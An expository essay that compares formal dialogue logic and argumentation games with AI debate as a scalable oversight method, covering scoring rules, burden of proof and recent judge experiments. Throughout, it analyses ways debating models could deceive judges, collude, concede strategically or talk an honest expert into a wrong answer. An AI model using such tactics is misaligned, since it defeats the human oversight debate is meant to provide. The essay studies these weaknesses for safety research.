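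The challenger of an "every" or "some" statement may ask about the range of cases or about what is being claimed about each case. In Immanent Reasoning, these words always come with a named range, so a player has to write either "every reported fault" or "every fault". The order of "some" and "every" is also explicit, so Alice would have to decide which of the two readings of "Some test catches every reported fault" she meant before stating it in this language.

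The opponent has to ask about the thesis's form before challenging it in the ordinary way because, as Rahman and colleagues explain, challenging the thesis means accepting that it is well formed. This is clearest with an "if" claim, which the opponent challenges by stating its first half. With cross-examination in AI debate, a debater who notices an ambiguity several rounds later can still question a copy of the other debater from the moment when that debater introduced it.

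Formation dialogues can also end without anyone examining the elementary parts. In the encyclopedia's example, the thesis begins "for every x in A", and the opponent asks the proponent to show that A is a set. The Socratic Rule lets the proponent assert this only if the opponent has asserted it first. The usual solution is to list "A is a set" among the concessions the opponent accepts at the start of the game. Whether A is a set depends on its content, and Rahman and colleagues leave such questions mainly to material dialogues.

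The iceberg argument would pass here, because "The iceberg's displacement increases" is a well-formed elementary claim. Both players could accept it as a proposition while one was thinking of the ice alone and the other of the ice and the air.

Another rule of Immanent Reasoning is closer to what the honest debater needs. When a player must supply part of a reason, the part they choose replaces the same request wherever it recurs in the play. A debate could treat definitions the same way. If the liar said that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, "the ice alone" would replace "the iceberg" throughout the argument, and the judge could see that the conclusion no longer followed.

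The 2019 trials used a simpler device. A debater could number a piece of text and refer to it later by that number. The judge could trust that the number stood for exactly the same words, though those words could still have two meanings.

### Whether the formal reading fits the question

Both readings of Alice's sentence about the tests would pass a formation dialogue, because each corresponds to a well-formed formula. The check therefore cannot show which reading matches the user's question. If the debaters choose the wrong one, the connective rules may lead them to a verdict that is correct for that reading but does not answer the user's question.

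Cross-examination has a similar limit, because a copy of a debater can explain what the debater meant, but the original question comes from someone else. While preparing dishonest arguments for the trials, the researchers sometimes found that a physics question was worded in a way that let them make a reasonable case for a different answer. They later let debaters ask a separate person what a question meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and had seen other problems from the same source, but did not see the debate or the official answer.

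In ordinary use, the debaters could show the person who asked the question both readings of "some test catches every reported fault" and ask which one they meant before arguing about either. But the person may never have thought about the difference. Viruses meet some definitions of life but not others, and someone who asks whether they are alive may have no particular definition in mind. If the rules accept only "yes" or "no", an honest debater cannot say that the answer depends on the definition, and has to defend an answer that is wrong on some definitions.

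## Arguments that new information can overturn

Debaters can agree on what a claim means, accept the same premises, and still disagree about whether it follows. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives the example of two people arguing over whether newspapers may report a politician's illness. Both accept that illness is a private matter, that the politician objects to publication, and that newspapers may not publish private information against a person's wishes. The first speaker concludes that newspapers may not report the illness. The second accepts every premise but points out that the politician is a cabinet minister whose illness might affect their work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The first accepts this but replies that the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that privacy takes priority when the risk is small.

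The conclusion had good support at first, then lost it, then regained it, although nobody withdrew a premise. This cannot happen in standard logic, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more. The same is true of Lorenzen's dialogues. A proponent who can win with four of the opponent's concessions can still win after the opponent makes four more, by ignoring the new ones. Prakken concludes from this, in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, that dialogue logic does not model genuine argumentation.

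People rarely have a complete list of exceptions to the rules they use, and they apply a rule when they know of no reason not to. Most arguments about ordinary facts rely on rules like this, such as that witnesses usually tell the truth, or that a repair record usually shows that somebody made the repair. The second speaker could instead be reinterpreting the privacy rule as having always had an unstated exception for ministers, and Prakken accepts that this is sometimes the best analysis.

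### Who has to mention an exception

A defeater is a consideration that removes the support an argument gives its conclusion, without showing that the premises are false. The philosopher John Pollock described two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater only breaks the link between the premises and the conclusion. In an example of undercutting from Prakken's history, an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it removes this reason without suggesting that the object is another colour.

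Suppose the repair record lists the login fault as fixed, and Alice concludes that the team fixed it. Bob could rebut her conclusion by citing a user who encountered the fault after the supposed fix. He could undercut her inference by pointing out that a program automatically marks old faults as fixed. In both cases, Alice is still right about what the record lists.

Whether Alice or Bob has to prove who made an entry can depend on how Alice words her premise. Suppose every entry comes from either a person or a program. If Alice adds the premise "No program made this entry", Bob has to challenge it by stating that a program did, and he may then have to prove it. If she adds the equivalent premise "A person made this entry", she has to support it herself. When neither debater can find out who made the entry, the wording determines who loses. If Alice adds neither premise, her argument contains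 no connective that Bob could use to raise the matter.

Courts handle such arguments by dividing the burden of proof. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in 1949 that someone who claims a contract exists normally has to prove only that one side made an offer and the other accepted it. If one of them was insane at the time, the defendant has to prove that. A claimant who had to rule out every possible exception in advance could never finish. An honest debater needs the same protection, but the rule also protects a liar whose opponent does not know about the exception.

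Philosophers in the tradition of Else Barth and Krabbe adapted formal dialogues to real differences of opinion. Prakken describes a persuasion game, designed by Krabbe and Douglas Walton, in which a player who says that a car is safe because it has an airbag also commits to the unstated premise that if the car has an airbag, it is safe. The opponent must challenge or concede each premise. An opponent who knows that the brakes are faulty can challenge the unstated one. But players can attack an argument only through its premises, so an opponent who has conceded both must accept that the car is safe or withdraw a concession.

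### Arguments that attack one another

Formal argumentation, a branch of AI research, offers the closest thing to a repair. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed treating each whole argument as a point and drawing an arrow from it to every argument it attacks. This ignores the connectives inside the arguments. A set S of arguments defends an argument x under the following condition:

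for every y that attacks x, some z in S attacks y

A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks itself or another member, and the set defends all its members. The set defends a member if, for every argument that attacks it, some argument in the set attacks that attacker. As under the connective rules, the opponent makes the choice for "every" by picking an attack, and the proponent makes the choice for "some" by picking a reply.

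*Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) describes games that test whether an argument is acceptable. The proponent puts an argument forward, and the players take turns attacking each other's last argument until one has no legal reply and loses. The opponent may then go back and try a different attack, so the proponent needs a strategy that handles every attack. The repair record gives a simple example with three arguments.

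- **A:** The record lists the login fault as fixed, so the team fixed it.
- **B:** A program marks old faults as fixed automatically, so the record is no evidence of a repair.
- **C:** The team switched that program off before anyone reported the login fault, so it cannot have made this entry.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The proponent states A, the opponent replies with B, and the proponent replies with C. Nothing attacks C, so the proponent wins.

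Now suppose a user reports encountering the fault after the supposed repair, and the judge considers this report, argument D, stronger than the record. Then D attacks A, but A does not attack D. The opponent still loses by choosing B but can win by choosing D, as in an example from Prakken with the same pattern of attacks. The proponent has the same arguments as before but, because of the new information, no longer has a winning strategy.

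### The same disagreement under two procedures

Suppose a developer says that the team fixed the billing fault and a tester says that it did not. If the judge trusts them equally, their arguments attack each other. Whether the proponent can win with the developer's argument depends on which side may repeat arguments. In the grounded game, the proponent may not repeat an argument. In the credulous preferred game, the proponent may repeat arguments, but the opponent may not repeat one within the same line of play.

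| Turn | Grounded game | Credulous preferred game |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | The developer's argument | The developer's argument |
| Opponent | The tester's argument | The tester's argument |
| Proponent | No legal move | The developer's argument again |
| Opponent | | No legal move |
| Winner | Opponent | Proponent |

The results are the same if the proponent starts with the tester's argument. The grounded game therefore accepts neither argument, while the credulous preferred game accepts either one but not both together. Both games use the same arguments and attacks, so the difference in burden of proof comes entirely from the procedure.

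The two games apply different standards. The grounded standard first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then adds whatever the accepted arguments defend, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add. Here both arguments have attackers, so it accepts neither. Modgil and Caminada write that this standard sets "the highest burden of proof", because an argument cannot help to defend itself. Under the credulous standard, an argument only has to belong to some admissible set. The developer's argument forms such a set on its own, because it attacks its only attacker.

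Prakken's version of the grounded game also requires each of the proponent's replies to attack the opponent's argument without being attacked by it. He notes that neither this requirement nor the ban on repetition affects which arguments the proponent can prove. Without them, the players could answer the developer's argument with the tester's and the tester's with the developer's forever, but the proponent would still not win, because the opponent would always have a reply. In his version of the credulous game, by contrast, the proponent wins if play never ends, which is possible only when there are infinitely many arguments.

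Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, compares the credulous game to Socratic questioning. The questioner says that anyone who accepts the developer's argument must reject the tester's, and asks what the grounds are for rejecting it. The other player cites the developer's argument. The questioner may not repeat the question, because it has been answered, but can still win by leading the other player into a contradiction.

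For example, suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe because it looks sound. One inspector says that only the north cable is damaged, and another says that only the south cable is. Damage to either cable would make the bridge unsafe. If Alice answers the first inspector by citing the second, Bob can point out that the second inspector also considers the bridge unsafe. Alice then loses because she has relied on an argument that attacks her own. So even in the more lenient game, a debater can't defend a claim against two such critics by citing one to answer the other.

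In Caminada's version, the questioner may return to any earlier answer, and the discussion ends only when no questions are left or the proponent has lost. A single win by the proponent therefore shows that they have a winning strategy, which a single win in Lorenzen's dialogues rarely does. But this holds only if the list of arguments is fixed, and in an AI debate it is not.

Neither procedure is obviously right for AI debate. Under the grounded rules, a liar could block a true claim with any counterargument that the judge considered equally strong. Under the credulous rules, an honest debater could successfully defend the true claim, but a liar could also successfully defend its opposite. Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* uses the grounded standard for questions about what to believe and the credulous one for questions about what to do.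 This makes sense for the holiday debate, because someone with equally good reasons to visit Alaska and Bali can choose either, but equally good evidence for and against a passport arriving is no reason to believe that it will.

The debaters could also break a tie by arguing about the evidence, as the first speaker in the newspaper example did by giving privacy priority. If Alice shows that the tester checked the software before the repair, the tester's report no longer counts against the developer's. Her argument then wins under both procedures.

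### Reasoning together about values

Like the newspaper example, arguments about values often have exceptions and conflicting principles. In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil proposes that people and AI systems use dialogues of this kind to work out together what should be done. One existing approach has AI systems learn human values by observing people and asking them questions. Modgil objects that people do not always act ethically and are often unsure what is right, especially when a technology is new. In a joint dialogue, the AI system could contribute information and predictions, and people their values. Modgil compares this to the British committee on human fertilisation and embryology, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's work led to a law in 1990.

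The proposal draws on research by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved for producing and judging arguments in conversation. In their view, people reasoning alone tend to look for support for what they already think, but they do better in groups if everyone wants to find the truth or make the right decision. AI debate cannot rely on that condition, because it rewards debaters for winning.

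Modgil's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Standard frameworks take the ranking of values as given, but people argue about it, so Modgil and others have extended the frameworks to include arguments about which argument should prevail. People also leave out parts of their arguments. In one example, Paul says that newspapers should not report Tony Blair's affair because Blair is no longer a public figure and the affair is not in the public interest. Trevor replies, "but Blair is UN envoy for the Middle East". This could attack either of Paul's premises or his conclusion, so the software would have to prompt Paul to ask which. The dialogue's result depends only on what the participants have said, so a defeater that one of them knows but does not mention has no effect.

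### The problem of the last word

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski considers how to reward AI debaters for giving real defeaters instead of invented ones. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome would badly violate people's values, someone could explain to them why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater, a broader use of the word than Pollock's. His argument does not assume factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by dividing them into easier ones.

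An AI system trained only to criticise proposals would learn to invent convincing objections to good ones. Demski therefore assumes that bad objections also have defeaters, as do bad replies to objections, and so on. A reader pointed out that this assumption requires more than Armstrong's conjecture, because the judge also has to recognise the flaw once someone explains it.

In the proposed game, one debater makes a proposal, and the two take turns until neither has more to say or the debate ends at random. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement would defeat the previous one if nobody answered it. If so, the debater who made it gains one point and the other loses two. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores nothing for that turn.

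In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may move to a flat that does not allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains a point and the first loses two. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes, leaving both on minus one.

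The unequal scores are meant to stop a debater from winning just by speaking last. If the judge picks a winner only at the end, a losing debater has nothing to lose by making up another objection. If both debaters can always find a convincing objection, whoever speaks last wins.

Scoring each turn equally does not solve this. Suppose a debater gains one point for a convincing lie and loses one point if it is refuted, and the debate has a 10% chance of ending before the other side can refute it. Even if the other side always refutes the lie when it can, the liar gains 0.1 points on average, so lying is better than conceding. If the refutation instead takes away two points, the liar loses 0.8 points on average, so conceding is better.

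### Whether the scoring helps honest debaters

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the same penalty could stop an honest debater from objecting. Suppose the first debater lies, and the second knows a true objection but expects the first to have a convincing false reply 60% of the time. If the debate is unlikely to end before that reply, the second debater loses 0.2 points on average by objecting, and so does better to concede and let the lie stand. In a zero-sum debate, conceding would mean losing, so the second debater would still raise the objection.

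Kovařík had argued for keeping debate zero-sum for a related reason, which was that debaters may otherwise have to choose between pointing out a flaw and protecting their combined score. The two systems lost a combined two points in the kitten debate, but would have lost none with an immediate concession. Other readers also worried about collusion. Demski thought this concern treated the training process too much like a person, since a system trained only on the immediate results of each statement might not learn to cooperate. But Demski acknowledged that immediate concessions would be hard to interpret, because honest debaters would concede at once to a correct answer and debaters avoiding the risk of losing points would do the same for a wrong one.

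Shah also argued that the unequal scores were unnecessary if true arguments eventually leave a liar with no convincing reply, because the honest side would then make the last convincing argument in any long enough zero-sum debate. If every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski accepted this and added a note to the post withdrawing most of the case for the unequal scores. The remaining hope was that convincing lies, even if they always exist, are harder to find during training than true objections. Demski found this assumption difficult to justify and became somewhat less confident in debate.

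The discussion also covered whether a debater must answer the other side's argument at all. In Demski's example, one debater breaks the claim that 2 + 2 = 4 into simple, correct steps. The other says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the first debater's steps is wrong, the second says it does not know, but that its own argument shows there must be a mistake somewhere. If the debate follows the second argument, the liar can keep adding false steps until time runs out. Shah preferred rules that make each side examine the other's argument, and suggested following both arguments in parallel if necessary, which would take twice as much work.

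Lorenzen's rules would stop this liar, because the opponent has to challenge something the proponent has said and cannot defend a rival answer. But they would also stop an honest Bob from rebutting Alice's repair record by citing the user who encountered the fault after the supposed repair.

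## Assigned sides, concessions and blame

Rules can stop an honest debater from using good evidence, and they can also require it to defend a wrong answer. Many debate experiments assign each debater an answer before the argument starts, so if one answer is right and the other is wrong, one debater has to defend the wrong one.

Suppose the team fixed the login fault but not the billing fault, and the rules assign Alice the claim that the team fixed both. She knows this is false, so she cannot honestly assert it. If Bob asks about the billing fault, she has to support a claim she believes is false. She can defend the true half only if Bob carelessly asks about the login fault. The choices at each connective keep a player on the correct side only if she was assigned that side at the start.

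Alice could concede at once, but then nobody would test Bob's answer. She could also play devil's advocate and argue for the claim without believing it. The opponent in a formal dialogue often does this harmlessly, because nobody treats the opponent's statements as evidence about the world, but the judge in an AI debate does treat the debaters' statements as evidence.

Another option is to let the debaters choose their sides. The closest working precedent appears to be a kind of tournament that the computer scientists Ahmed Abdelmeged and Karl Lieberherr developed at Northeastern University.

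### Tournaments in which players choose sides

Abdelmeged (2014), in *Organizing Computational Problem Solving Communities via Collusion-Resistant Semantic Game Tournaments*, tried to design contests in which the contestants test one another's solutions to computational problems. Organisers usually prepare the tests themselves, which can be a huge job. For one 2013 contest, they collected 2.86 gigabytes of compressed test problems. In a 1535 contest, the mathematicians Tartaglia and Fior gave each other 30 cubic equations to solve. A referee can easily check the solution to a cubic equation, but it may be very hard to check a program's report that a puzzle has no solution.

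Abdelmeged's remedy was to express each problem as a claim containing "every" and "some" and have the contestants play Hintikka's game on it. In one example, each puzzle lists conditions on letters that can each be true or false, and the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible. The claim is that every puzzle has an answer that no other answer beats. One player, the verifier, defends the claim, and the other, the falsifier, attacks it.

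1. The falsifier sets a puzzle.
2. The verifier gives an answer, which makes each letter true or false.
3. The falsifier gives a rival answer.
4. The organiser counts the conditions that each answer meets. The falsifier wins if the rival answer meets more, and otherwise the verifier wins.

The organiser never has to find the best answer. If the verifier's answer meets eight of ten conditions and the falsifier's meets nine, the verifier has missed a better answer.

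The claim is true because each puzzle has a limited number of possible answers, at least one of which must be the best. Every competent contestant therefore wants to be the verifier. When two contestants choose the same side, the rules force one of them to take the other side. If the forced player wins, the other player must have made a mistake, but if the forced player loses, Northeastern University's *Formal Two-Party Debates* says "we cannot blame the opponent because she was forced".

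A player forced to take a side in this game can stay honest because each move either poses a puzzle or answers one. A falsifier who offers a rival answer is not asserting that the claim is false. A debater who has to argue for a false answer in ordinary language will find it harder to avoid such assertions.

Each contestant in Abdelmeged's tournament is a program that chooses its side by playing the claim against itself. It counts as a verifier if the verifier's side always wins, counts as a falsifier if the falsifier's side always wins, and drops out if the results are mixed. An AI debate could use a similar test to see which answer a debater can best defend, but with a fallible judge, the winning side might only be the more persuasive one.

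A player can also sincerely choose the wrong side. In one of Northeastern University's examples, the verifier has to defend the claim that n^0.1 is never larger than 1,000 + (log n)³ for any n above 1,000. The claim first fails when n is about 2 × 10⁶⁵. Someone could check an enormous number of cases, choose to be the verifier and still lose, so losing on a chosen side shows that a player made a mistake but doesn't show that the player lied.

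### Counting losses instead of wins

Contestants may collude by losing on purpose to help a friend. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol compete over a true claim, and all three choose to be the verifier. Each pair plays two games, swapping sides in between. Alice and Bob play perfectly. Carol knows how to win as the verifier but deliberately loses to Bob in that role. Abdelmeged compares four ways of scoring the results.

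| Player | Wins | Losses | Wins against an unforced player | Losses on the player's chosen side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Bob finishes ahead of Alice under the first three methods, although she played just as well. They tie only under the last method. Abdelmeged calls a loss on one's chosen side a fault and ranks players by how few faults they have.

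Abdelmeged also proves that any ranking that resists this kind of collusion must depend on faults. The proof assumes that winning never lowers a player's rank and losing never raises it. A ranking resists collusion if Alice cannot fall relative to Bob because of a game outside her control, meaning one she did not play or one she lost in a forced role.

Suppose Alice beats Carol. The game cannot lower Bob relative to Alice, because he did not play in it, or Alice relative to Bob, because she won. It therefore has no effect on how Alice and Bob compare. By similar reasoning, only games in which Alice or Bob committed a fault can affect that comparison. Conversely, if the ranking of two players depends only on their faults, Alice can fall relative to Bob only through a fault of her own.

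Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge in Formal Sciences*, extended the result to other two-player games that cannot end in a draw. They also had students in an algorithms course play such games in groups of three. Under a collusion-resistant ranking, the top places go to players they call quasi-perfect, who may have weaknesses that no opponent has exposed. Carol can no longer lower Alice's rank, but she can still choose not to expose Bob's mistakes. Bob then stays level with Alice unless someone else exposes them.

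Northeastern University's *Side-Choosing Games (SCGs)* says that, even without collusion, one side's success in a game "is not a proof" of its position, though it gives some indication of whether the claim is true and how skilled the player is.

### Who is to blame when an honest debater loses

Counting faults is fair only if the organiser settles the final claim correctly. In that case, a player who starts with a winning strategy and loses must have made a mistake. In an AI debate, such a player may lose because the judge made a mistake.

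Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge, the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer. Twelve came from a test of logical reasoning. The honest debater lost 11 of these because of the judge's logical errors and one because it argued poorly. It had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use this. The other 12 came from a test of questions that language models tend to answer falsely. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the honest debater argued poorly in two debates. The honest debater was clearly at fault in only three of the 24 debates, so a scoring rule that counted every loss on a chosen side as a fault would mostly have punished it for errors it didn't make.

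A fallible judge also makes it harder to decide how to treat a forced player. If a devil's advocate risks nothing by losing, it can try any misleading objection, and Alice takes the blame if the judge accepts it. Punishing it for losing also causes trouble. The critic in the experiments by Wells and colleagues was in effect a forced falsifier whenever the solution was correct, and it learned to denounce solutions it had just accepted.

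### Assigned and open roles

In their main experiments, Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine sets, and every question had two possible answers. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. When the researchers assigned the answer each AI had to defend, judges were more accurate with debate. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably made consultancy easy to beat.

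They also tested open debate, which frees only one side from an assigned answer. That debater, called the protagonist, defends the answer it would have given on its own, and the other debater has to defend the alternative. The protagonist was right on 88% of questions about an article that the judge could not see, 84% of text questions without an article, and 71% of questions that included images, so the other debater had to defend a wrong answer just as often. Because both debaters were copies of the same model, the other debater was also arguing for an answer that the model had rejected.

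Judges noticed the protagonist's wrong answers much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, where a lone consultant defended its preferred answer, but they agreed with its right answers somewhat less often. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the protagonist is right. Each percentage point of accuracy lost on the right answers cancels a gain of about seven points on the wrong ones if the protagonist is right 88% of the time, and about two and a half points if it is right 71% of the time. On the questions about articles, open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless suggest that noticing a stronger model's mistakes may matter most when the judge's verdicts are used for training.

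They obtained these results by sorting debates they had already run with assigned answers, so no debater chose a side. They also didn't train the models to debate. The models' developers had already trained them to be honest, among other things, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. Kenton and colleagues left a fully open version for future work, in which both debaters choose freely and may choose the same answer. The Northeastern tournaments already have a rule for when both debaters choose the same answer.

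### Ceding or challenging an objection

A debater who cannot choose which answer to defend may still be able to choose which points to contest. In the 2019 trials, Barnes and colleagues assigned both debaters their answers. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. Under the rules they considered most promising, each round worked as follows.

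1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, each with two to four short claims.
2. Each may object to particular claims in the other's argument or to its overall structure, using at most 250 characters for all the objections together.
3. Each debater either cedes or challenges every objection to its own argument.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections. One debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

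The debate ends after a set number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain. The judge then decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it. Prakken's 2005 dialogue games offer a similar choice, since each move either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it.

Suppose Alice argues that the team fixed every reported fault, and her evidence is that the repair record lists a fix for each one. Bob objects that the record leaves out faults reported by phone. If Alice concedes this, the objection becomes part of her argument. She can no longer rely on the record being complete, but she can still win if the judge thinks her answer holds despite the gap. If she challenges the objection, the whole debate may be decided by whether the record covers phone reports.

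Barnes and colleagues had no settled way to pick among several challenged objections, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater pick. Alice must therefore be ready to argue against every objection she challenges, just as she must be ready to defend either half of an "and". The burden with objections comes entirely from the procedure, since the objections need not contain any connectives.

If Alice cedes an objection, she is bound by it, but the dispute about it ends, because only challenged objections lead to new rounds. Krabbe describes a duty to accept the consequences of what one has conceded, which would let Bob ask Alice to grant whatever follows from her concession. The 2019 rules provide no separate round for this, so the judge may have to work out what the concession implies.

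If the debaters concede every objection before the rounds run out, the researchers tell the judge to draw two conclusions: the judge would probably have accepted any of these objections after a debate about it, and there was no other obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted.

Neither conclusion is secure. The first depends on what would have persuaded the judge, which may differ from what is true. Suppose Bob makes a false objection that Alice expects the judge to believe. If she cedes it, she adds a claim she believes is false to her argument. If she challenges it, she may lose the debate. A liar in the same position can cede whatever is convenient. The second conclusion relies on silence as evidence, but a debater who faces four flawed claims has only about 60 characters for each objection and may have to leave one out.

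The meaning of a concession also depends on what the debater stands to gain or lose by making it. Under Demski's scoring scheme, a debater might concede just to avoid the risk of losing points. In the 2019 trials, where one side's win was the other's loss, a debater would concede a point only if this seemed to improve its chances of winning. A judge who sees only the concession cannot tell whether the debater found the objection correct, harmless or too hard to answer.

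### Resolving a disagreement together

The debaters in the 2019 trials could concede individual points but had to keep their answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, tests a method that lets either side adopt the other's answer.

The researchers first had two expert models answer each question independently, and kept 620 cases in which exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), three collections of expert-level questions. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges.

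In the debates, each expert defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, they could keep their own answer or adopt the other one. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and the judge then gave a verdict. Under both methods, each expert started with an answer it believed. But an expert that concluded during a debate that its answer was wrong still had to defend it.

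| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads independent arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate expert alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. In each pair, one expert was right much more often than the other. When the researchers repeated the comparison on a sample in which the two were right about equally often, disagreement resolution did better in 11 of 12 combinations, so its advantage was not just a result of weaker experts deferring to stronger ones. In the original sample, though, anyone who knew which expert was more accurate would have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and following that expert.

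The judge had little influence on the result. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Most of the wrong verdicts therefore came from experts who had agreed on the wrong answer after one of them gave up the right one, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, at least for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Debate did better by 2.8 and 3.7 percentage points in the two groups with such judges.

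The researchers assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that both methods are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is fundamentally dishonest. Their assumption leaves out dishonest experts, the case that debate is mainly meant to handle. A dishonest expert could talk an honest one into adopting its answer, and the judge would almost certainly accept the result. In a debate, the honest expert would at least keep arguing, although debate's low accuracy in these tests suggests that this might not be enough. The researchers also did not train models with either method, so the results do not show whether experts rewarded for reaching agreement would learn to agree too easily.

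### Rivalry and cooperation in logical dialogues

Logicians have a related dispute about whether Lorenzen's dialogues leave any room for cooperation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus. Catarina Dutilh Novaes has argued that the original dialogues are purely adversarial, but Hodges's point that some attacks help the other player counts against this. Others, including Mathieu Marion, treat the dialogues as giving and asking for reasons. According to the encyclopedia, rivals can do this for a shared goal such as finding out the truth.

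These positions are partly about different things. The rules of a dialogue give the players opposite goals, but a move can help the other side, and people can set up a contest for a shared purpose. AI debate also combines rivalry and cooperation. The debaters compete because the designers want a true answer, and a debater who concedes a valid objection helps both its rival and the judge. Disagreement resolution also changes the players' goals by asking both to look for the right answer.

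The opponent in the Bali play helped the proponent, although they shared no goal, because the rules allowed nothing else. In disagreement resolution, an expert may always keep its answer, so a dishonest expert can keep a false one however strong the evidence against it.
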